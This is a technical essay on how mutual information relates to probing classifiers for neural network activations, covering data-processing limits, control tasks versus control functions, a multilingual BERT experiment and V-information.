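# Mutual information between neural activations and concepts: what it says about probes, and where its estimators fail

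## Activations, probes and mutual information

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of an input, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, from a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the input. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The two often give different answers about how much a network's activations reveal about a concept. Much of the dispute over what probes show is about which answer one wants and whether anyone can compute it.

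A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation, R. In a language model, each layer computes one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and in large models each vector has thousands of entries. The concept label, Y, is the property to look for, and it takes only a few values, such as noun, verb and adjective, or true and false. R and Y are random variables because the inputs come from some population of sentences or images. Any measure of how much R reveals about Y is therefore an average over that population, and a different choice of inputs can change it.

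### How a probe works

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing with the example of a model that labels the sentiment of a text. A researcher runs the model on some sentences, records the activations at one layer, and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict each word's part of speech from those activations. The sentiment model stays frozen. The probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model, which is one reason people disagree about what a good score means.

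The usual choice is a linear probe, which takes only weighted sums of the activation's entries. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it this form:

probabilities of the labels = softmax(W·R + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training picks W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability that the probe gives to the true label. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 0.15 bits when the probe gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits when it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. For a linear probe this loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Alain and Bengio compare their probes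 to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once without affecting it.

In a more recent experiment, Bürger and colleagues (2024; summarised in *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026) ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, and trained a linear classifier on its activations. At layer 12, with some preprocessing, the classifier labelled 94% of the test statements correctly. So a linear readout can recover truth from that layer, at least for unambiguous statements like these. This doesn't show that Llama uses the same information when it produces text, because an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

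### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone has looked at anything else:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is "yes" 90% of the time, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, because always guessing "yes" is usually right. A label with sixteen equally common values has an entropy of 4 bits. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the entropy of part of speech in English text at 3.61 bits for sixteen tags, which is below 4 bits because some tags are more common than others.

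Conditional entropy, H(Y|R), is the uncertainty that remains once R is known, averaged over the values of R. Suppose R is a single yes/no reading that agrees with a balanced label 90% of the time. After any reading the odds are 90 to 10, so 0.47 bits remain. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

In this case it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A reader that is right nine times in ten thus has only a little over half of the available information, which is worth remembering when comparing accuracies with bits. For the English tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained given the activations of BERT, an early and much-studied language model. That puts the mutual information at about 3.38 of the possible 3.61 bits. (It is an estimate, because they had to train a probe to get it.)

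Mutual information is an average reduction in uncertainty, so a single observation can still leave one less certain than before. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and the label is "yes" when at least one lands heads, the label's entropy is 0.81 bits. Learning that the first coin landed tails raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, because the label then depends entirely on the second coin. Learning that it landed heads removes all uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the first coin carries about 0.31 bits about the label. *Information measures*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, proves that an observation never increases uncertainty on average.

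The proof goes through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution Q stands in for another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y)/Q(y)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the true odds are 50–50 and a probe assigns 90–10, the divergence is 0.74 bits. The probe's cross-entropy is 1.74 bits, of which one bit is real uncertainty and 0.74 bits come from the probe being wrong about the odds. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.53 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

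Mutual information is a KL divergence, and *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. It compares the true joint distribution of Y and R with the distribution they would have if they were independent but each kept its own frequencies. In the example of the 90% reading, the four combinations of Y and R have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, whereas independence would make each 0.25. The divergence is 0.53 bits, as before. This form shows that mutual information is never negative, is zero exactly when Y and R are independent, and is symmetric between them.

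There is also a ceiling. Uncertainty about a label with few values cannot fall below zero, so

I(Y;R) ≤ H(Y)

with equality only when R settles the label completely. Alain and Bengio's example is a detector for lions in photographs of the savannah: lion or no lion, there is at most one bit to find, however many pixels the photograph has. The same goes for an activation with thousands of entries and a balanced true/false label. If the label is "yes" 90% of the time, the most that any activation can carry about it is 0.47 bits. No such small ceiling applies to the mutual information between an activation and the *input*, and for continuous variables that quantity can be infinite.

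### What processing can and cannot do

The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no computation on R can increase what it reveals about Y. For any function c,

I(Y;c(R)) ≤ I(Y;R)

Since c(R) is computed entirely from R, the pair of R and c(R) carries exactly as much information about Y as R alone. That total is also the information c(R) carries about Y plus whatever R adds once c(R) is known. The added amount cannot be negative, so c(R) carries at most as much information about Y as R does. For instance, if R takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability and Y is that value, R carries 2 bits about Y. If c(R) records only whether the value is odd or even, it carries 1 bit.

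This makes a probe's output useful evidence about the activation it was computed from. Suppose that half the test statements in the Llama experiment were true, and that the classifier's 6% of errors were split evenly between true and false statements. Its outputs would then carry 0.67 bits of information about whether a statement is true, so the activations would have to carry at least that much.

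The theorem also applies from layer to layer, because each layer computes its output from the one before, so no layer can have more information about the label than its parent. Alain and Bengio began from this observation, yet on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw input to 31% near the top. Even in an *untrained* network for handwritten digits, whose random weights encode no knowledge of digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% with depth. The upper layers contained no new information about the label, but a linear probe could read it more easily there. Alain and Bengio concluded that networks work to produce convenient representations, and that information content in Shannon's sense is irrelevant. They also wrote that every layer has less information than its parent, which is stronger than the theorem, because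 the theorem allows the two to have equal information.

In a language model, the data processing inequality applies to everything a layer passes on, and a single token's vector is only part of that. The word "love" by itself could be a noun or a verb, but in "love is blind", an example from Pimentel and colleagues, the rest of the sentence shows that it is a noun. A transformer's attention mechanism moves information between tokens, so the vector for "love" can contain more information about its part of speech at a later layer than at an earlier one. The extra information comes from the neighbouring words' vectors at the earlier layer.

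The data processing inequality can hold with equality, most simply when the function g applied to the activation R is invertible, meaning that a second function can undo it. The inequality gives I(Y;g(R)) ≤ I(Y;R). Since R can be computed from g(R), it also gives I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;g(R)), so the two quantities are equal. Rotating an activation, multiplying it by a thousand, or applying any other invertible function, however complicated, therefore leaves its mutual information with any label unchanged.

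An invertible affine map of the activations (any combination of rotating, stretching, shearing and shifting) doesn't affect what a linear probe can predict, because new weights can absorb the change exactly. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, treat this as a good reason to use linear probes. They proved that if two language models give identical outputs, then under mild conditions an invertible affine map connects their final-layer activations, so a probe that depended on one model's particular coordinates would be measuring something arbitrary. But an invertible nonlinear map can hide a label from every linear probe, or make a hidden one readable, without changing the mutual information I(Y;R).

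### A label that is the product of two signs

The smallest example of this has two coordinates. Let R₁ and R₂ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the label be their product, Y = R₁·R₂, which is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. In different notation, this is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, which has been a standard test case for classifiers since the 1960s.

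The label is balanced, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The two coordinates together determine the label, so H(Y|R) is 0 and I(Y;R) is 1 bit, the most it could be. R₁ alone carries 0 bits about the label. If R₁ is +1, the label equals R₂, and if R₁ is −1, the label is the opposite of R₂, so either way the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1. By the same reasoning, R₂ alone also carries 0 bits. Someone who examined the coordinates one at a time would therefore find no information about the label.

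A linear probe computes a score z = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + b and converts it into a probability for Y = +1. The margin, Y·z, is positive when the score is on the correct side of zero, and its size is the probe's confidence. The margins of the four equally likely points sum to zero whatever the weights and bias are, because every term cancels. The cross-entropy loss at each point is log₂(1 + e^(−margin)). This function is convex, so the average loss cannot be lower than the loss at the average margin of zero, which is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The best linear probe reaches this minimum by setting its weights and bias to zero, which gives every point a probability of one half.

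Accuracy gives a different verdict. Four correct answers would need four positive margins, which cannot sum to zero, so no straight line separates the classes; Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026), in *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem*, give the equivalent proof for inputs coded 0 and 1. Three correct answers are possible, though. The score R₁ + R₂ − 1 manages it:

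| R₁ | R₂ | Label Y | Linear score: R₁ + R₂ − 1 | Hidden-layer score: abs(R₁ + R₂) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 (wrong) | +1 |

This threshold is right 75% of the time on a label where guessing gets 50%. Since the margins sum to zero, the margin of the one misclassified point, in the last row, is as large as the other three combined, with the opposite sign. Accuracy counts this as a single error, but the point's cross-entropy is 4.4 bits, which brings the average over the four points to 1.44 bits, worse than the 1 bit from predicting 50% for every point. Someone who reports accuracy from a well-placed threshold and someone who trains the same kind of probe on cross-entropy could therefore disagree about whether a linear probe finds anything in these four points.

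One hidden layer removes the difficulty. One unit outputs R₁ + R₂ when this is positive and zero otherwise, and a second does the same for −(R₁ + R₂). Adding their outputs gives the absolute value of R₁ + R₂, which is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. Subtracting 1 gives a score that is correct everywhere, as the last column of the table shows. Multiplying the score by a large enough constant brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero. Seilkhan and Taizhanov found the same difference with noisy data. Logistic regression, which is a linear probe, could not represent the pattern reliably, while a small network with one hidden layer reached perfect test accuracy with a hundred points around each corner.

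We can also make the linear probe succeed by changing the activation instead, replacing the pair (R₁, R₂) with (R₁, R₁·R₂). This map is invertible, since multiplying the two new coordinates gives back R₂, so the mutual information is still 1 bit. But the second coordinate is now the label, so a linear probe reads it perfectly.

Real networks may do something like this on their own. Marks observed in 2024 that directions encoding the XOR of two input features are common in trained models. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examines this observation in a toy network, where a linear readout could also recover the XOR but needed much larger weights than a readout of either feature alone. The two-sign example therefore shows that activations can carry information that a linear probe can't read, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

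Researchers have drawn three lessons from such gaps. Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as an attempt to estimate I(Y;R), so for them the best probe is the one that predicts best, however complicated it is. Others hold that only information that a limited reader can extract should count, and they measure how much a chosen family of probes can extract. In the two-sign example, linear probes extract 0 bits and probes with a hidden layer extract 1 bit. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether it is linearly decodable, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) lists attempts to connect the two questions. Information-bottleneck researchers instead use mutual information to track what each layer keeps and discards of its input. These groups disagree about facts as well as preferences: whether the layers of a real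 network lose any information, how far a probe's accuracy can diverge from the mutual information, and whether anyone can reliably estimate mutual information from a finite sample of activations with thousands of coordinates.

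## The view that probing estimates mutual information

Nobody can compute the mutual information I(Y;R) directly, because that requires the true probability p(y|r) of every label given every activation. A probe learns a substitute, q(y|r), from examples. Pimentel and colleagues preferred the most accurate probe, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple, and their preference follows from a short derivation.

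### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

Take a single input with activation r and true label y. The probe's loss on it is −log₂ q(y|r). Adding and subtracting log₂ p(y|r) splits this loss into two parts:

−log₂ q(y|r) = −log₂ p(y|r) + log₂ [p(y|r)/q(y|r)]

Now average over the whole population of inputs. The left side becomes the probe's expected cross-entropy. The first term on the right becomes H(Y|R), the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the activation. The second becomes the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's, averaged over activations. This is the approximation gap, and it measures how far the probe falls short of the ideal reader:

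cross-entropy = H(Y|R) + approximation gap

Subtracting both sides from the label entropy H(Y) gives

H(Y) − cross-entropy = I(Y;R) − approximation gap

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side cannot exceed the mutual information. Any probe therefore gives a lower bound on I(Y;R).

In the earlier example, a reading agrees with a balanced label 90% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A probe that assigns the indicated label a probability of 90% has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so its estimate is exactly right. An underconfident probe that assigns 70% has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits and an estimate of 0.36 bits. An overconfident probe that assigns 99% has an estimate of 0.32 bits, and one that assigns 99.99% has an estimate of *minus* 0.33 bits, which is a valid but useless lower bound. All four probes have an accuracy of 90%, because they always pick the indicated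 label.

For a given set of activations, H(Y|R) doesn't depend on the probe, so a probe with a lower expected cross-entropy than another has an approximation gap that is smaller by the same amount. This is the whole argument for choosing the best probe. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, a linear probe gives the wrong answer in the two-sign example, 0 bits instead of 1.

The bound holds for expected loss on new data. A large probe can memorise its training labels and bring the training loss close to zero even if the activations are noise, so only the loss on held-out examples counts, and a small test set adds sampling error to that. Because p(y|r) is unknown, the gap is also unknown, however careful the evaluation. Comparing two probes can show which is closer to p(y|r), but not how close it is.

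### Control tasks, and whether the probe has just learned the task

The preference for simple probes was based on a serious concern about what a high score means. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether it shows that the activations represent parts of speech, or only that the probe has learned to tag parts of speech from its many labelled examples. For instance, a probe might recognise the word "walk" in an activation and remember that "walk" is a verb, an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

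Their remedy was a control task. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, drawn with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and relabelled the corpus so that each word had its random tag wherever it occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar. A probe can predict them only by working out which word it is looking at and remembering that word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones, and Hewitt and Liang wanted it to be high. They measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

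| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is a tenth of a point better at the real task and more than twenty points better at memorising random labels. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the extra capacity might explain the small gain on the real task, and that one should be wary of drawing conclusions about the activations from such a probe.

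Pimentel and colleagues replied that there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activations encoding the structure. The derivation gives this claim a precise meaning. What a probe has learned about "walk" helps with a new sentence only if the activation identifies the word as "walk". Training can teach a probe to use the information in an activation, but it can't provide information about a sentence the probe has never seen.

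They also asked what is wrong with memorisation, since learning words is a large part of knowing a language. They pointed out that the control task removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, because a word such as "love" gets one random tag and keeps it in every sentence. The best possible solution is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is unseen. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at looking things up.

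Hewitt and Liang noticed that the larger probe often mistook singular names ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. They suspected that it was combining separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" in a way that revealed little about ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the larger probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to mislead. Both points are weak because the difference in accuracy is 0.1 points and Hewitt and Liang were guessing at the cause of the errors.

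The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang proposed that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it more. Pimentel and colleagues take this kind of difference to show only that some information is more accessible in one layer than another. That may be true, but Hewitt and Liang were asking about accessibility, so the disagreement here is more about which question to ask than about the facts.

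The 2020 critique missed another flaw in the control task. Hewitt and Liang assumed that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by running a part-of-speech control task on a randomly initialised model, and control accuracy dropped substantially with all three probing methods. So control accuracy depends both on how much the probe can memorise and on how easily it can read word identity from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this, since the same kind of linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second.

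### Control functions and the gain

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that a probing result needs a baseline, but instead of a control task, which changes the labels, they used a *control function*, which keeps the real labels and changes the activations. Their function replaces a word's activation, which depends on the entire sentence, with a fixed vector for that word, c(R), which is the same in every sentence. c(R) is a function of R as long as the word can be identified from its activation. They derive this condition from the mild assumption that no two words in context get exactly the same activation.

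The *gain* is how much more the activation tells us about the label than the fixed vector does:

gain = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R)

The difference I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality. It equals the conditional mutual information I(Y;R|c(R)), which is the information that the activation adds beyond the fixed vector c(R). For parts of speech, this is the information that comes from context.

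To estimate the gain, one trains a probe on each kind of vector and subtracts the cross-entropies. Each cross-entropy is too high by its own approximation gap, so

estimated gain = true gain + gap of the baseline probe − gap of the activation probe

The estimate is thus a difference between two lower bounds and is not itself a bound. It is correct if both bounds fall short of their true values by the same amount. If the activation probe's bound falls short by more than the baseline probe's, the estimate is too low and can even be negative.

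### The experiment on eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues took activations from multilingual BERT and compared them with two baselines. One was fastText, which learns a fixed vector for each word from a large body of text. The other was a one-hot vector, which only identifies the word, so the probe has to learn everything about the word from the labelled data. For every estimate, they trained 50 neural-network probes with randomly chosen depth, width and other settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and reported its cross-entropy on a separate test set.

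The English figures for BERT given earlier, with 0.23 of 3.61 bits remaining, come from this experiment. The best fastText probe left 0.39 bits and the best one-hot probe 0.64. The estimated gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the label entropy. The table gives the results in bits for all eleven languages. Some gains differ in the last digit from what the rounded columns imply. The last column is for a second task, in which the probe predicts the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject or object, from their vectors.

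| Language | Part-of-speech entropy | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
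| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

For parts of speech, the estimated gain over fastText was negative in six languages: Basque, Finnish, Indonesian, Tamil, Turkish and (barely) Telugu. For dependency labels, it was positive in every language and largest in English, at 12% of the label entropy. But BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left about the English dependency label, reducing it from 1.00 bit to 0.45.

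The negative gains can't be real. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of approximating the ideal reader from a finite training set, which was worse for BERT's activations than for fastText's vectors. In Turkish, the BERT activation carries at least as much information as the fastText vector, so the true uncertainty remaining given BERT is at most 0.23 bits. The best of 50 BERT probes left 0.36 bits, so its approximation gap must be at least 0.13 bits, apart from sampling error, and could be much larger. A probe that first worked out the word from BERT's activation and then looked up its fastText vector would have given a tighter bound, so the "choose the best probe" rule calls for using it. Random search over ordinary networks didn't find anything equivalent. More labelled data would presumably help, but the amount of data doesn't fully explain the negative gains, since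 Finnish had about 163,000 training tokens and a negative gain while Marathi had about 3,000 and a positive one.

The two baselines, one-hot and fastText vectors, both identify the word, unless two words share the same fastText vector. An ideal probe would therefore leave the same uncertainty with either. The actual probes left 0.39 and 0.64 bits in English and 0.23 and 0.88 bits in Turkish, and these differences come entirely from approximation gaps. In each of the eleven languages, the difference between the two baselines on parts of speech is bigger than the estimated gain of BERT over fastText. The positive gains in the table are therefore not much more trustworthy than the negative ones.

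The true gain still can't be larger than the uncertainty that the fixed vector leaves, and the fastText probe gives an upper bound on that uncertainty. Context can therefore add at most about 0.39 bits to what the word alone tells us about an English part of speech, and at most 0.11 bits in Czech, however good or bad the BERT probe is. This supports the claim by Pimentel and colleagues that part-of-speech labelling is a poor test of what a model has learned about context.

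They also drew a more radical conclusion. Under their assumption about unique activations, BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about the label as the sentence itself, so perfect probes would measure how much context matters in a *language* and reveal nothing about BERT. They ended by asking for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but didn't attempt one.

### Whether the two kinds of control are equivalent

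Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged the same derivation to defend the question that Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed:

cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y;R) + approximation gap

A low loss can have two distinct causes, informative activations or a small gap, and a small gap means that the probe has learned the task well. I think both sides are right about different comparisons. When comparing probes on the same activations, only the gap can change, so the probe with the lowest loss is best. When comparing BERT with fastText, or one layer with another, the information and the gap can both change, and the loss doesn't separate their effects. The negative gains are an example.

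Zhu and Rudzicz then compared the two controls. If selectivity is measured as a difference in cross-entropies rather than accuracies, its error, like that of the gain, is a difference between two approximation gaps plus a constant. They showed that, with ideal randomisation, the errors of the two methods differ only by terms that don't depend on the activations. But their proof treats the control labels as independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's control task they aren't, because each word keeps its random tag and the word can be identified from its activation. A probe with more capacity can learn those tags better, which is what selectivity was meant to detect. The equivalence therefore holds for an idealised control task and may fail for the original one.

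The experimental support is also weaker than it sounds. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the *same* control correlated about as weakly, between 0.06 and 0.18. These low correlations could equally mean that all of the criteria rank probes very noisily. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend choosing probes by comparison with a control rather than by loss alone, but selectivity and gain also increase when a probe does worse on the control. Pimentel and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing the two probes separately, each for its lowest loss.

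### What later work did with the argument

BERT dates from 2018 and its scores on these tasks are outdated, but the derivation doesn't depend on the model. Later researchers have mostly accepted the derivation and ignored the advice that came with it.

Some of the researchers who originally proposed this view were among the first to move away from it. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) agreed that looking only for the most accurate probe reveals something about the sentence but not about the representation. Looking only for the simplest probe is no better, because one-hot vectors then rank above BERT. They proposed plotting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity. They also called for harder tasks, because a dictionary lookup already labels 86% of English words with the right part of speech. When probes had to reconstruct the full grammatical tree of a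 sentence, BERT did clearly better than fastText in four of five languages, the exception being Marathi.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, traced the problem to the assumption of unlimited data. They defined a quantity that depends on what a learner can extract from a given number of examples. Unlike mutual information, it can be negative, because a learner with few examples may predict worse with an activation than without it. They found negative values for BERT when labelled data were very scarce.

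Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Conditional probing* that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They preferred to measure the information that a restricted family of probes can use. They observed that Pimentel and colleagues define the gain as conditional information but estimate it as an ordinary baseline comparison, with one probe for the baseline and another for the activation. Their alternative gives the second probe both the baseline and the activation, so the score does not fall when the activation lacks information that the baseline already provides. For parts of speech in ELMo, the ordinary comparison gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, and conditional probing narrowed the gap, giving 0.22 and 0.20.

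Others still used the bound to compare probes. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) looked for the individual neurons that encode properties such as number and tense, and considered the best probe to be the one with the highest estimate of mutual information on held-out data. They mainly used linear classifiers, though, and found that non-linear ones had only modest advantages.

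Recent practice is similar. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes to avoid the risk that a non-linear probe would solve the task by itself, and reports that non-linear probes raised accuracy without changing the conclusions. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trains both kinds and treats a large difference between them as a sign that the information is encoded non-linearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, recommends control tasks and the least expressive probe that works, partly because a powerful probe might construct the property out of noise. The derivation shows that this cannot happen on average over new data, and the survey suggests that such false positives probably come from test sets that are too small.

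## The view that only information a limited reader can use counts

An encrypted document can carry exactly as much mutual information about its topic as the original. In a toy version of RSA, a public-key cipher, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and anyone can encrypt a number below 33 by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The message 4 becomes 31, because 64 leaves a remainder of 31. Every message gives a different ciphertext, so the ciphertext determines the message, and someone without the private key can recover it by encrypting all 33 candidates and looking for a match. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so the same search would take far too long to finish. RSA's security depends on the assumption that no much faster method exists. If that assumption holds, the ciphertext is close to useless to anyone without the private key.

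Mutual information is the same for both documents because it is defined for a reader who knows every true probability and can do any amount of computing. The two would differ under a cipher whose key is random, secret, as long as the message and used only once, because the ciphertext alone would then carry no information about the message. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used the RSA example to argue that machine learning needs a different quantity. Hewitt and colleagues made the same argument about probes. If a function gives every possible sentence its own integer, and BERT never gives two sentences the same activations, then the integer and the activations have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence, even though the activations are far more useful. Pimentel and colleagues had accepted this equality,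 but Hewitt and colleagues took it as a reason not to estimate mutual information at all.

### V-information

Xu and colleagues start by fixing a set V of predictors, which they call a predictive family. Each predictor f takes an activation r and returns a probability for every label, written f[r](y). It can also make a prediction with no activation at all, written f[∅](y). The definitions are then

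H_V(Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](Y)

H_V(Y|R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[R](Y)

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

The last quantity is the V-information, or usable information, from R to Y. It is the number of bits by which the activation lowers the best cross-entropy any member of V can reach. (Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, since probes may approach the best value without reaching it.) V must also satisfy optional ignorance, which means that a predictor can always disregard the activation, as a linear probe can by setting its weights to zero. This condition guarantees that V-information is never negative and is zero when R and Y are independent.

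If V contains every possible predictor, one of them gives the true probability p(y|r), and V-information equals mutual information. If V is smaller but can still match the overall frequencies of the labels, as a linear probe can with its constant term, then H_V(Y) = H(Y), and the decomposition of cross-entropy from the previous section gives

I_V(R→Y) = I(Y;R) − the smallest approximation gap of any probe in V

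Pimentel and colleagues treat the gap between the mutual information and a probe's estimate of it as an error that a better probe would reduce. On this view, the gap is information that the reader can't use, so the measure should exclude it. The linear case needs no new method, because training a linear probe and subtracting its held-out cross-entropy from the label entropy already gives an estimate of linear V-information.

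Some familiar statistics are also special cases of V-information. If Y is a continuous number and V contains linear predictions with Gaussian noise of fixed size, V-information is the amount of variance that a linear regression explains. Dividing by the total variance gives the usual R². *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) measures how much text adds to forecasts of a time series by subtracting the R² of a linear model without the text from the R² of one with it. Without the division, V-information depends on the units of Y. Measuring Y in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000 but leaves mutual information unchanged, so V-information can exceed mutual information for some choices of V, though not when Y is a label like part of speech.

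In the two-sign example, where the label is R₁·R₂, the linear V-information is 0 bits. Replacing the pair (R₁, R₂) with (R₁, R₁·R₂) raises it to 1 bit without changing the mutual information. Decrypting a document has the same effect for a reader who understands English but can't break ciphers. So computation can increase usable information, violating the data-processing inequality. This fits Alain and Bengio's finding that linear probes improved with depth.

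The inequality still holds for any function c that the reader could apply before making a prediction while still using a predictor in V. Applying such a function in advance cannot increase V-information. This is why rotating an activation doesn't help a linear probe, and why multiplying the two signs doesn't help a probe with a hidden layer, which extracts 1 bit either way. V-information is also asymmetric. Computing RSA ciphertext from a message is easy and the reverse is hard, so for a reader with limited time, the message carries far more usable information about the ciphertext than the ciphertext does about the message.

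### What the finite-sample guarantee requires

Nobody can average over the whole population of inputs, so a researcher has to estimate V-information from N examples. Xu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate is within

4·(Rademacher complexity) + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true value. Rademacher complexity measures how well the log probabilities from V can fit random noise on N examples, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. B is a limit on the size of the log probabilities. The theorem needs such a limit, and an ordinary linear probe doesn't have one, because with large enough weights it can give the true label a probability arbitrarily close to zero. One has to restrict the weights or clip the probabilities. The examples must also be independent draws from the population, which words from the same sentence are not.

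For linear predictions of a continuous quantity with unit Gaussian noise, the bound is explicit. If the activation has length at most k_x, the target has length at most k_y and the weights have total size at most 1, the error is at most

(M/√(4N))·(1 + 4√(2 ln(1/δ))), where M = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π

The number of coordinates does not appear in the bound, but the bound grows with the length of the activations, so it does not guarantee reliable estimates in thousands of dimensions. With both lengths equal to 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.45 bits for ten thousand examples and 0.045 bits for a million. An activation with 4,096 coordinates of size about 1 has a length of 64, which raises the bound for ten thousand examples to over 300 bits. Shrinking the activations to length 1 restores the small bound, but the cap on the weights then leaves a much weaker reader. The guarantee is good when V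 is small, so getting a good guarantee for long activations requires restricting V.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the best member of V on the sample. Training does find it for a linear probe, but nobody knows whether it does for a large neural network. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) explicitly assumes that its fine-tuned language models have reached the optimum. If the model trained with the input falls short of the optimum, the estimate of usable information is too low.

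### Single examples and baselines

V-information is an average over many examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues, in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), introduced a version for one example. Let g be the best predictor without the activation and g′ the best predictor with it. The pointwise V-information of an activation r with label y is

PVI(r→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[r](y)

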